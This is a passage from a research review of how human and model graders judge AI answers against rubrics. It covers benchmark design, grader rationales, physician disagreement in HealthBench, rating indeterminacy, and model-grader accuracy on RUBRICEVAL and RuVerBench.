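A single technical fault can account for many of the failures in a category. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, grouped experts' written reasons for preferring other work to a model's. Claude, Grok and Gemini lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Much of GPT-5's formatting problem was obvious defects, including black squares in over half of its PDFs. A change to the prompt removed the squares. These models are now old, but the example shows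 that a common reason for failure isn't necessarily a deep weakness.

How researchers choose prompts also affects the mix. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a spreadsheet benchmark, each author started from work that leading models had already failed to do for them. Gosai and colleagues had contributors talk to a model until it failed at one assigned ability, such as remembering a detail from an earlier turn. The contributors then wrote criteria for that ability alone, so an answer that was rude, or wrong about something else, could still pass.

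This is a sensible way to build a hard test, because questions that every model answers correctly can't separate good models from bad ones. But the resulting counts depend as much on the test as on the models. To find out how a chatbot usually fails, someone would have to grade a random sample of its ordinary conversations against criteria that cover all eight reasons. Of these studies, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* by Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) comes closest. It used real conversations but counted only faults carried over from the assistant's earlier turns. A model found such faults in 104 of 729 answers from GPT-5.2.

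### Real rationales from a model grader

Huang and colleagues also published dozens of short justifications written by their model grader, GPT-5, which compared pairs of answers instead of grading each one pass or fail. Both answers in a pair responded to the same user message, but one was written with the full conversation history and the other with less of it. GPT-5 chose the better answer or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic, and justified each choice.

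Even so, many of GPT-5's reasons would fit a pass-fail rubric. It failed answers for calculation errors ("claims 348TB instead of ~148TB"), factual errors ("misidentifies the author"), broken constraints ("violates the strict JSON-only requirement") and missing content ("stops before computing submerged depth"). It wrote that another answer "barely addresses the actual question about hot spare configuration", and that one "fails to honor the user's earlier requirement" to keep two drives for backups.

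None of the published examples concerns harm, rudeness or refusal. This is unsurprising because Huang and colleagues removed conversations that a classifier marked as toxic, and their grading prompt covered completeness, accuracy, clarity, helpfulness and relevance.

The set-up probably also caused some of the complaints. GPT-5 often described answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, as rambling or unfinished. But GPT-5 was also shown that model's private reasoning along with the final answer, and the model had to stop after 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A user who saw only finished answers might have complained about other things.

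One of the researchers checked the grader, GPT-5, by judging 80 comparisons by hand, 20 for each of four models. The researcher agreed with GPT-5 in 74 cases on quality and in 75 on staying on topic. This is good evidence for GPT-5's choices, though it comes from a small sample and a single person. It is weaker evidence for GPT-5's reasons, because a grader can pick the right answer for the wrong reason, and the researcher read the justifications but did not report how many were accurate.

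### What makes a rationale usable

A usable rationale lets someone else check the verdict without grading the answer again. It has to name the criterion, point to the relevant passage and say how the passage falls short. The five-word rationale "Claims 348TB instead of ~148TB" identifies the passage and the error, but not the criterion. GPT-5 wrote that another answer "contains major inaccuracies", which leaves the reader to find them.

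Precise rationales also make a grader's own mistakes easier to catch. In one case, GPT-5 corrected the total paid on a mortgage from $876,971 to $877,071, with monthly payments of about $2,923.57. Multiplying that payment by 300 months (25 years) gives $877,071, so the correction is right and the answer was off by $100.

Naming the criterion is especially important for penalties, where "false" means the answer avoided a fault. In the grading prompt for *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions, a concise answer gets "false" on the penalty criterion "the expression is verbose". Anyone who counted every "false" as a failure would count the answer's concision against it.

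Pointing to a passage is harder when the problem is an omission. The grader can instead list what the answer contains, as in the rationale about fresh air in the first table. Another example in the *LEXRUBRIC* prompt does this for a statement that a user will read out in court. The rationale lists the facts the statement covers, then the claims it omits, such as interest and legal costs.

The most serious of three common faults in rationales is contradicting the verdict. For example, a grader might fail an answer for exceeding the five-step limit but write, "The list has five steps, which is within the limit." Either the verdict or the explanation must be wrong, but only the verdict affects the score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two similar cases in the grading of students' mathematics, in which the model grader named the student's key error but still gave too many points.

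Graders' written critiques seem more likely to support their judgments when they answer yes or no than when they give scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model check whether critiques supported the verdicts. True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques more often than ratings from 0 to 10 did in seven of eight settings. This may be because a critique has less to justify when there are only two options. The check is useful for finding verdicts to regrade, but it can't detect a mistake that appears in both the critique and the verdict.

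A grader can also fail an answer for lacking something the criterion doesn't ask for. For example, a grader might write, "The list has five steps, but it never mentions gloves." The omission is a real weakness, but the answer meets the five-step limit and should pass that criterion. If a separate criterion covers gloves, the answer loses points twice for the same omission.

The third defect is restating the criterion with "not" added. "The answer does not tell the user to air the room" may be true, but the same sentence would fit every answer that failed this criterion, so it doesn't show that the grader read this one. The *LEXRUBRIC* prompt includes a rationale like this as a model. In the example, an assistant tells a user to ignore a court summons and skip the hearing. The rationale is only that the assistant did not tell the user to take the summons seriously and appear on time or consult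 a lawyer, which is nearly the whole criterion. "The answer tells the user not to attend the hearing" would be shorter and identify the actual mistake.

### When the same observation supports either verdict

Sometimes the grader describes the answer accurately but the verdict is still disputable. The mortgage answer is a near miss, like the hiker's food list that came out slightly under its calorie range. If the criterion is "calculates the total correctly", two graders could write the same rationale about the missing $100 and reach opposite verdicts.

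Near misses like this are common. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 examined 1,492 cases where a model had got a question wrong, and judged that 40% of the answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. Gemini 4 Carbon put the figure at 32%, although the two models agreed on the main cause of the error in 84% of cases. The disagreement didn't affect the scores because each question had a definite answer, but many rubric criteria have no clear line between pass and fail.

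Expert graders face the same problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners score the same Thai law essays from 0 to 10. On one question, some essays reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the official grading rules don't cover. One examiner gave these essays 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. All three had the same model answer and the same facts, but they disagreed about how much the missing citation mattered. More detailed rationales would not have settled that disagreement.

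Under *LEXRUBRIC*'s explicit rule for partial fulfilment, an answer fails if it misses any requirement in the criterion, or if its wording is so general that the grader has to read too much into it. But when a criterion introduces examples with words such as "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't have to cover them all. An answer can therefore meet "requires prior notice (for example, 30 days in writing)" without mentioning the 30 days.

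This rule works well when a criterion has separate parts, but it can't settle every question of wording. In one published example, about a counterfeit cigarette case, the criterion requires the answer to point out that two men may be suspected of either of two crimes. The grader failed the answer, saying that it described the men's conduct as more consistent with those crimes but never directly stated that they might be suspected of them. Another grader could quote that description as proof that the answer had made the point.

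The grader failed the answer for cautious wording on one criterion but overlooked it on another. The second criterion required a clear conclusion that the men had *not* committed a third crime, and it ruled out conditional conclusions. The answer passed, even though the grader's own notes summarise its conclusion as "usually" not, unless further evidence proves that the men took part.

Partial refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a user asks for a letter that complains to a landlord about mould and threatens to publish the landlord's home address. The assistant writes the complaint, leaves out the threat and suggests contacting the housing authority. A grader could accurately write "The answer declines part of the request" as the reason for failing the answer on "writes the letter that the user asked for" or for passing it on "refuses to help with the threat". If the criterion is "handles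 the request appropriately", the same reason could support either grade.

In *LEXRUBRIC*, legal experts agreed that an answer in such cases should refuse unsafe help and offer lawful alternatives when appropriate. The letter would probably do well under this general standard, but graders could still disagree about how much help is enough. The criteria "leaves out the threat to publish the address" and "complains about the mould" are narrower and would leave less room for dispute.

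It is also unclear how unhelpful an answer must be before it counts as a refusal. Kelly and colleagues use the term only when the provider's safety system blocks a response. Separately, they found that 4% of wrong answers declined to give anything definite. Rao and Callison-Burch describe another borderline case, over-hedged answers that discuss the subject at length but leave the user with nothing to act on. A criterion about the content avoids the question. A flat refusal and a page of vague cautions both fail "States how much bleach to add to a litre of water", so the grader doesn't have to decide whether the cautions count as a refusal.

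## Where human graders disagree

Expert graders often disagree even when they have the same training and judge the same answer against the same criterion. The most detailed evidence comes from HealthBench, because OpenAI released the individual verdicts of its physician graders. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to find what the disputed cases have in common.

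### The HealthBench verdicts

For each verdict, a physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then marked the criterion as met or not met. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. All the cases use 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, so the results may not carry over to its tens of thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

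The physicians gave a pass 77.0% of the time and split on 22.5% of cases. Chance alone would produce splits on about 35% of cases, so their kappa is roughly 0.36. A majority vote can't settle most of these splits, because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders.

Borgohain and Mariathas then measured how much of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between physicians and how much from differences between criteria. Differences in physicians' strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation, so knowing who graded a case hardly helps to predict the verdict. Another 15.8% comes from some criteria being harder to meet than others. Neither factor accounts for the remaining 81.8%. A typical physician's pass rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average, while a typical criterion's is about 17 points above or below.

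The 81.8% remainder includes more than disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise in the physicians' judgment, but their statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers, which a grader is supposed to notice.

Their figures allow a rough breakdown of the variation. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two graders of the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 here, out of a total variance of 0.18. So about three-fifths of the variation is disagreement over the same case, and very little of that comes from some physicians being more lenient overall. A little under a quarter of the variation comes from differences between answers that the physicians agree about.

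Physicians may disagree for at least two reasons. One physician may react differently from another to a particular kind of case, for example by caring more about drug interactions. Verdicts may also vary by chance, since a physician who is tired or reads quickly might grade the same case differently the next day. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much each source contributes. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that chance could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, based on a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Reading slides is a different task from grading chatbot answers, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

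### What makes a split more likely

Very few features of a case helped predict whether physicians would disagree on it. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters a fair amount for whether an answer passes, but it accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Medical specialty had no clear effect either. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. The 26 specialties differed slightly overall, but no two of them differed reliably. Physicians were also no more likely to agree when they graded within their own specialty. This last result is weak because the data don't record physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer them from the cases each physician graded.

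Evaluative wording explained less of the disagreement than the usual drafting advice suggests. Three models classified the parts of each criterion as factual, procedural or evaluative. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more evaluative parts, but accounting for this improved predictions of disagreement by only about 1%. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying rubrics made model graders agree more on a set of news summaries, but not on HealthBench.

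Neither result shows that wording is unimportant. About 70% of the HealthBench parts were evaluative, which left little plain factual wording to compare them with. The three models also disagreed about which parts were evaluative. A better test would have physicians grade the same answers against a vague and a precise version of each criterion.

Missing information had a much clearer effect. For 711 of the conversations, a separate group of physicians recorded whether the user's message left out needed context or was ambiguous, and whether the medical question was unsettled.

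| Physicians' label for the conversation | Cases | Share with a split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | baseline |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds that graders disagreed were 0.39 for conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, about two and a half times the 0.15 for conversations with no uncertainty. These odds are the share of cases with a disagreement divided by the share without one. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

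The physicians were judging answers, not solving the medical question. If the evidence on a screening test is mixed, two physicians can both know this and agree that a good answer should say so. But they may disagree when the user leaves out relevant details. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning their age, their other medicines or whether they are pregnant, one physician may picture a healthy adult and pass a short, reassuring answer, while another may picture someone with kidney disease and fail it.

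Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that supplying missing details would remove some disagreement. That is plausible, but they did not test it by adding details to a conversation and having physicians grade it again. They also didn't hold the criterion constant in their comparison, and conversations with missing context may have criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the answer asks for the right information. Even if the comparison is sound, the labels explain only about 3% of where splits occur.

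Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagree on middling ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the study's measure of quality was the share of physicians' verdicts that were passes. If two physicians each grade an answer on two criteria, they give four verdicts. Four passes mean they agreed on both criteria, and three mean they disagreed on exactly one. Random verdicts would produce the same link between middling scores and disagreement.

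To check for this, they recalculated quality without the case in question. The measure of fit fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, so most of the original relationship came from counting the same verdicts twice. The remaining relationship was still far too strong to be a coincidence, though they warn that the correction may not remove all of the overlap.

The quoted rates support the claim that physicians agree on good answers, but not that they agree on bad ones. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where quality was above 94%. In the lowest group they split on 38.5%, well above average, but that group includes everything below 50%. It therefore mixes bad answers with middling ones and can't show that physicians agree about the bad ones. The biopsy research more clearly supports the idea that borderline cases are hard. Pathologists matched a separate panel's diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only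 48% of the time on borderline slides.

Software could not find the disputed cases in advance. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the answer, did slightly better than guessing, and one that used a numerical summary of the whole text did no better. A developer therefore can't easily send only the disputed cases to extra graders.

### Comparing agreement across tasks

Human graders agree far more on some other tasks. The two human reviewers in *SLR-Eval*, the software design benchmark, agreed on 89.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.75, about twice that of the HealthBench physicians. This difference does not mean that the software reviewers were twice as careful.

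The reviewers had an easier kind of question. Each *SLR-Eval* criterion describes a particular flaw or fix that the project's maintainers had discussed, and the drafting rules required each criterion to specify which near misses earn no credit. A HealthBench physician may have to decide whether an answer was cautious enough for a patient about whom little is known. The two software reviewers also passed fewer criteria (27.7% and 32.3%) than the physicians did (77.0%). Kappa corrects for the difference in pass rates but not for the difference in difficulty.

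Agreement figures also depend on the number of graders and labels. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items. This is much lower than 89.6% partly because five people have many more chances to differ than two. If each grader independently gives the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, two graders will agree on 82% of answers, while five will all agree on only 59%. The annotators also had more than two labels to choose from, which lowers the figure further.

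Agreement on overall quality can hide disagreement on individual criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers to research tasks. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics, but they agreed better on each answer's overall quality. How much of a conversation graders see can also change their verdicts.

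#### Human agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the best a model grader could achieve. Borgohain and Mariathas take this view of HealthBench, where GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's shortfall from a perfect score mostly to disagreement among the physicians, not to weaknesses in the model.

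Disagreement between graders limits how often a model can agree with them, but that limit is higher than the rate at which the graders agree with each other. A model can match both physicians when they give the same verdict and one of them when they split. If they split on 22.5% of cases, a model could agree with an individual physician up to about 89% of the time on average, even though the physicians agree with each other only 77.5% of the time. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine model verdicts matched the two reviewers 92.4% and 89.7% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers matched each other. This doesn't mean the models are better judges than people, because taking a majority reduces the effect of individual quirks, which remain in a single human verdict.

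Model graders tend to err where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders who sorted texts into categories, and found that the mismatches were concentrated in texts that also divided the humans. It attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts or instructions rather than to faults peculiar to models.

Human disagreement doesn't explain all of a model grader's errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted items from three benchmarks by how much people agreed on them. In the benchmark on summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo fell clearly short of the human standard even on the items where people agreed most. Anyone who cites human agreement as a ceiling should therefore also report how the model grader does on the undisputed items.

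### Settling disagreement or recording it

Researchers disagree about what a split verdict means. Some treat it as an error to remove through voting, discussion or clearer rules. Others argue that more than one verdict can be reasonable, and that keeping only a single reference label discards this information.

Majority voting works well when graders' mistakes are independent. If three graders are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. Graders can also settle disagreements well by discussion if there is evidence to check. Before anyone used the *SLR-Eval* criteria, two researchers separately reviewed all 1,709 drafts, agreed to keep 1,314 unchanged, and settled the rest by discussion. For example, they dropped one criterion because it demanded a feature that the maintainers had suggested but never adopted, which both researchers could check in the record.

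The strongest case for clearer rules comes from Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Working at Cisco, they wrote long documents that define categories of harmful conversation and rule on the edge cases. The one on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Three people and three models then used these documents to label 392 conversations. On whether the user was seeking help with a non-violent crime, the three people failed to reach a unanimous verdict 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the models. (When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so this is about 20% disagreement per pair, close to the HealthBench rate.)

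Berlin and Swanda looked at all 91 verdicts on which the majority of people differed from the majority of models, and found two recurring mistakes. Annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged each category separately. They also reacted to alarming language without applying the written test, for instance by flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target. In both cases the annotators had a rule and didn't follow it, probably because nobody can keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind. Neither mistake reflects a considered difference in values.

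A detailed rule can lead graders to agree even if its answer is wrong. When Berlin and Swanda's sources conflicted over whether criticising a public figure's work counts as harassment, the team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. Everyone who follows the ruling will now agree, but that doesn't prove a different ruling would have been wrong. Berlin and Swanda also judged the 91 disputes against documents they had helped to write.

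In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale. They agreed little, even though they had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising. The intraclass correlation, which would be close to 1 if they agreed, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every quality. They differed most on answers about hallucinations and suicide, and least on answers about ADHD.

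Much of this disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clear the chatbot was about its limits, including 96% of the answers that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

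Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion couldn't settle the disagreement, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a defensible view of what a chatbot owes its users. Longer training might produce agreement, but only by teaching the group to conform. Averaging the two views would give a score that neither psychiatrist believes is right. One of the three said in an interview that a good response can't be identified with an objective test, the way some illnesses can with a blood test.

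This is convincing about the psychiatrists' values but less so about pass-fail grading. They differed over what to require, and the rating scale let each of them apply a private requirement. If the criterion were "reminds the user that it is an AI" or "suggests professional help", all three would probably have given the same verdict on nearly every answer. HealthBench's criteria are at least closer to this kind, which may be one reason why so little of the variation there is explained by which physician did the grading. The dispute would then be about which requirements to include in the rubric and how much each is worth. That would be better, because readers can see those decisions and object to them.

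Some criteria are hard to narrow in this way, especially those about offence and safety. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes an exchange in which a person proposed to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. These groups had only 23 and 25 members, and the researchers picked the example to illustrate their point, so the exact gap means little. Still, it would be odd to say that either group had made a careless mistake. The majority label was "unsafe", but it would not have been if all the raters had answered as the White raters did.

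#### When one grader accepts both verdicts

Graders may disagree with each other, and a single grader may also think that both yes and no are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise when the grader lacks context or the criterion uses a loosely defined word such as "toxic". Most grading forms require a single verdict, so they don't record that the grader found both verdicts reasonable.

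Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced pass-or-fail verdicts alone can't distinguish graders who think only one verdict is reasonable from graders who would accept either. Suppose that 60% of graders pass an answer and 40% fail it. Perhaps 60% think only a pass is reasonable and the other 40% think a pass would be wrong. Or perhaps 20% think only a pass is reasonable, while the other 80% would accept either verdict and choose at random. Half of that 80% would pass the answer, which again gives 60% passes, even though no grader thinks a pass would be wrong.

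When more than one verdict is reasonable, people and models may choose between them differently, which matters when choosing a model grader. When models judged whether a summary was fluent, some that answered "no" would also have accepted "yes" about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time. A model could therefore share people's view of which verdicts are reasonable and still appear to disagree with them. Across 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a grader by the usual measures of agreement could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by their own method. They judged performance by how well a grader matched people's decisions about which content to filter out, or how well it estimated how common a fault is.

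The 31% figure comes from a simulation of what could happen. Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices and had not asked them which verdicts they found reasonable, so they simulated the hidden doubts across the range they had seen in models. If people rarely find both pass and fail reasonable, the usual measures do much less harm.

Their main remedy is to add a "maybe" option to the form and tell graders to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, graders can tick every verdict they would accept. For data that already exist, collecting both kinds of verdict on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. Telling graders when to use "maybe" is important because an undefined "unsure" could also mean that the grader didn't understand the question. *SimBench* (2025) describes a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 173 people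 in the United States and India rated for safety. The rating options included "unsure" without specifying which of these meanings was intended.

#### Telling the causes apart

Both sides can point to real cases, so each split has to be examined to see which kind of disagreement it contains. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules that predicted the rater's verdicts from features of the conversation, such as a harmful request or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to the verdicts of safety experts.

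Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions or better training should reduce this error. Others failed replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts passed these replies, but the safety policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough, so the people in charge of it need to decide.

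A third kind of disagreement was between groups of raters. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about whose view should count in such cases, because a majority vote would discard the smaller group's view.

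The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between these causes are blurry. Clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. The researchers' rules for assigning a cause are also guesses based on the raters' behaviour, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons. A rater who seemed to misread the instructions may have believed that a friendly reply to a hateful message is unsafe.

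Still, this kind of analysis requires many people to grade each answer and researchers to keep every verdict. When two HealthBench physicians disagree, it is impossible to tell from their verdicts alone whether one of them misread the answer, they imagined different patients, or both would have accepted either verdict.

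## Where model graders go wrong

Model graders are easier to study than physicians, because researchers can collect thousands of verdicts from the same grader and read a rationale for each. The best current models match carefully checked human labels about nine times in ten when the criterion is clear, and less often when it is vaguer. Whether a grader passes too many answers or too few depends on the task, the prompt and the model.

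### Verdicts that divided four graders

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 3,486 items, each with a request, an answer and one criterion. The requests and criteria came from existing tests of how well models follow instructions, and people had written or checked every criterion. Nine small and mid-sized models wrote the answers, so the researchers did not plant the failures.

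Models labeled the benchmark in three rounds. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded an answer against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. In the second, the same four models graded each remaining criterion separately and gave a rationale. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy part of the benchmark. In the third, two arbiters, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four rationales for each item still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which both arbiters agreed became the hard part, and the researchers dropped the rest.

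Two people checked a sample of 160 labels and agreed with 85.0% of them (kappa 0.70), which leaves 24 that they thought were wrong. Most of these are probably in the hard half. In an earlier trial on items that people had labelled, the four graders were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed, while the arbiters were right on 85.4% of the disputed items.

| Grader | Easy half (balanced accuracy) | Hard half (balanced accuracy) | Part in making the labels |
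|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% | One of the four graders |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% | One of the four graders |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6% | Arbiter |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% | None |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | Arbiter |

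GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their grader, did little better than chance on the hard half. That half contains only items on which four capable graders disagreed twice, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-4o gets nearly half of its ordinary verdicts wrong. On each of these items, at least one of the four must have disagreed with the label, so their average score can't be above 75% if they repeat their verdicts. This selection partly explains the low scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Even the easy half contains only items on which the graders disagreed in the first round. The source tests contained 20,685 criteria, and about five in six never reached the benchmark.

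o3's score needs a different caution. Every label in the hard half is a verdict that o3 itself gave as an arbiter, so its 84.8% shows how often it reached the same verdict again without the other graders' rationales. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is better evidence that a model can do well on these items, because it had no part in the labelling. With so many labels in doubt, though, small differences between the top graders mean little.

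Pan and colleagues also compared grading methods, using GPT-4.1 and an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one criterion per call and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%, respectively. Writing a rationale before the verdict added 7 to 9 points with either method.

Judging criteria separately probably does help, because a verdict on one criterion can shift with the others in the same call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this effect rubric interference. But the benchmark's design exaggerates the benefit. It includes only items on which the four graders disagreed when judging whole lists, so at least one grader had already been wrong using that method. The labels in the easy half are also GPT-4.1's own verdicts from judging criteria separately. The hard half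 doesn't have this second problem, and the advantage there shrinks to 4 or 5 points. The benefit of writing a rationale holds up better in the hard half, at 7 points for GPT-4.1 and 12 for Qwen2.5-32B when they judged criteria separately.

Model graders had the most trouble with five of the 13 types of criterion: staying on topic, following a format, general quality, completing a task and keeping to a role. Four graders averaged 75% to 78% on these types and 79% to 82% on the others. Surprisingly, they scored highest on criteria that depend on earlier turns. For one role criterion, the grader must decide whether the answer fits the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, which people could disagree about too. The difficulty with format is more surprising, because a program can often check it.

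Accuracy depended more on the choice of grader than on the type of criterion. When judging whether items were in the required order, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%.

### Newer graders and human labels

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, avoided most of these problems by having people label every item. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 items about AI-written research reports and 843 about coding agents (AI systems that edit software by running commands and changing files). For the coding items, the grader reads a record of everything the agent did. These records average about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 7,000 for the reports.

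A hired team and an internal group separately labelled all 2,458 items. The two groups agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They had already removed criteria that were subjective, that combined several conditions, or that nobody could check from the material. For example, one removed criterion required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date.

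| Grader | Research reports (balanced accuracy) | Coding agents (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired team | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal group | 93.6% | 86.2% |

The best models did about as well as one of the two human groups. The comparison slightly favours the people, because their verdicts helped determine the final labels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was close to guessing on the research reports.

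Coding records are harder for most graders, probably because the evidence is scattered. A grader also has to search the whole record to confirm that something never happened. One item required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the agent, treating the new file as already known.

Judging five criteria in one call lowered the scores of five graders by about 20 to 35 points on these long records. On research reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Peng and colleagues ran this test on a fifth of the benchmark, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the test supports the finding from *RUBRICEVAL*, using labels that don't depend on the method being tested.

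Newer models agree with human graders less than 90% of the time on some kinds of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three low-priced models released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on two sets of yes-or-no criteria. The models matched teaching assistants' verdicts on students' chemistry answers 76% to 79% of the time, and the majority verdict of physicians on HealthBench 70% to 80% of the time.

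These models are cheaper than the leaders on RuVerBench, but price doesn't explain the whole difference. Another small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 88.1% on the research reports. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), graders decided whether an image description supported, contradicted or left out a particular fact. The smallest grader, Qwen3-8B, had a kappa of 0.89 with the human majority, compared with 0.94 among the human annotators. A small model can grade well if the criterion names a fact and the text is short. The HealthBench criteria often require judgment, and physicians disagree on many of them.

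Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities without a rationale. All graders received the same criteria, with no examples or tuning. Jev was right on 81.0% of the chemistry verdicts and 77.1% of the HealthBench ones. In six comparisons with the three language models on these two sets, Jev was significantly more accurate three times and never significantly less accurate. The cheapest language model cost 29 times as much as Jev over the whole study.

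This is consistent with the finding that writing a rationale helps, because the two results concern different kinds of model. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B are general models that do better when they work through a question in writing, while Jev's makers built it to classify. A written rationale can therefore help a general model reach a good verdict, but good verdicts don't require one. However, a developer who uses a decision model loses the explanation that would help someone check a disputed verdict.

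### Whether graders make the same mistakes

If graders made different mistakes, a second one could catch many of the first one's errors. Two of these studies appear to conflict on whether graders do make different mistakes.

Peng and colleagues compared the grading errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. They conclude that errors come more from each model's own tendencies than from some criteria being hard for all the models.

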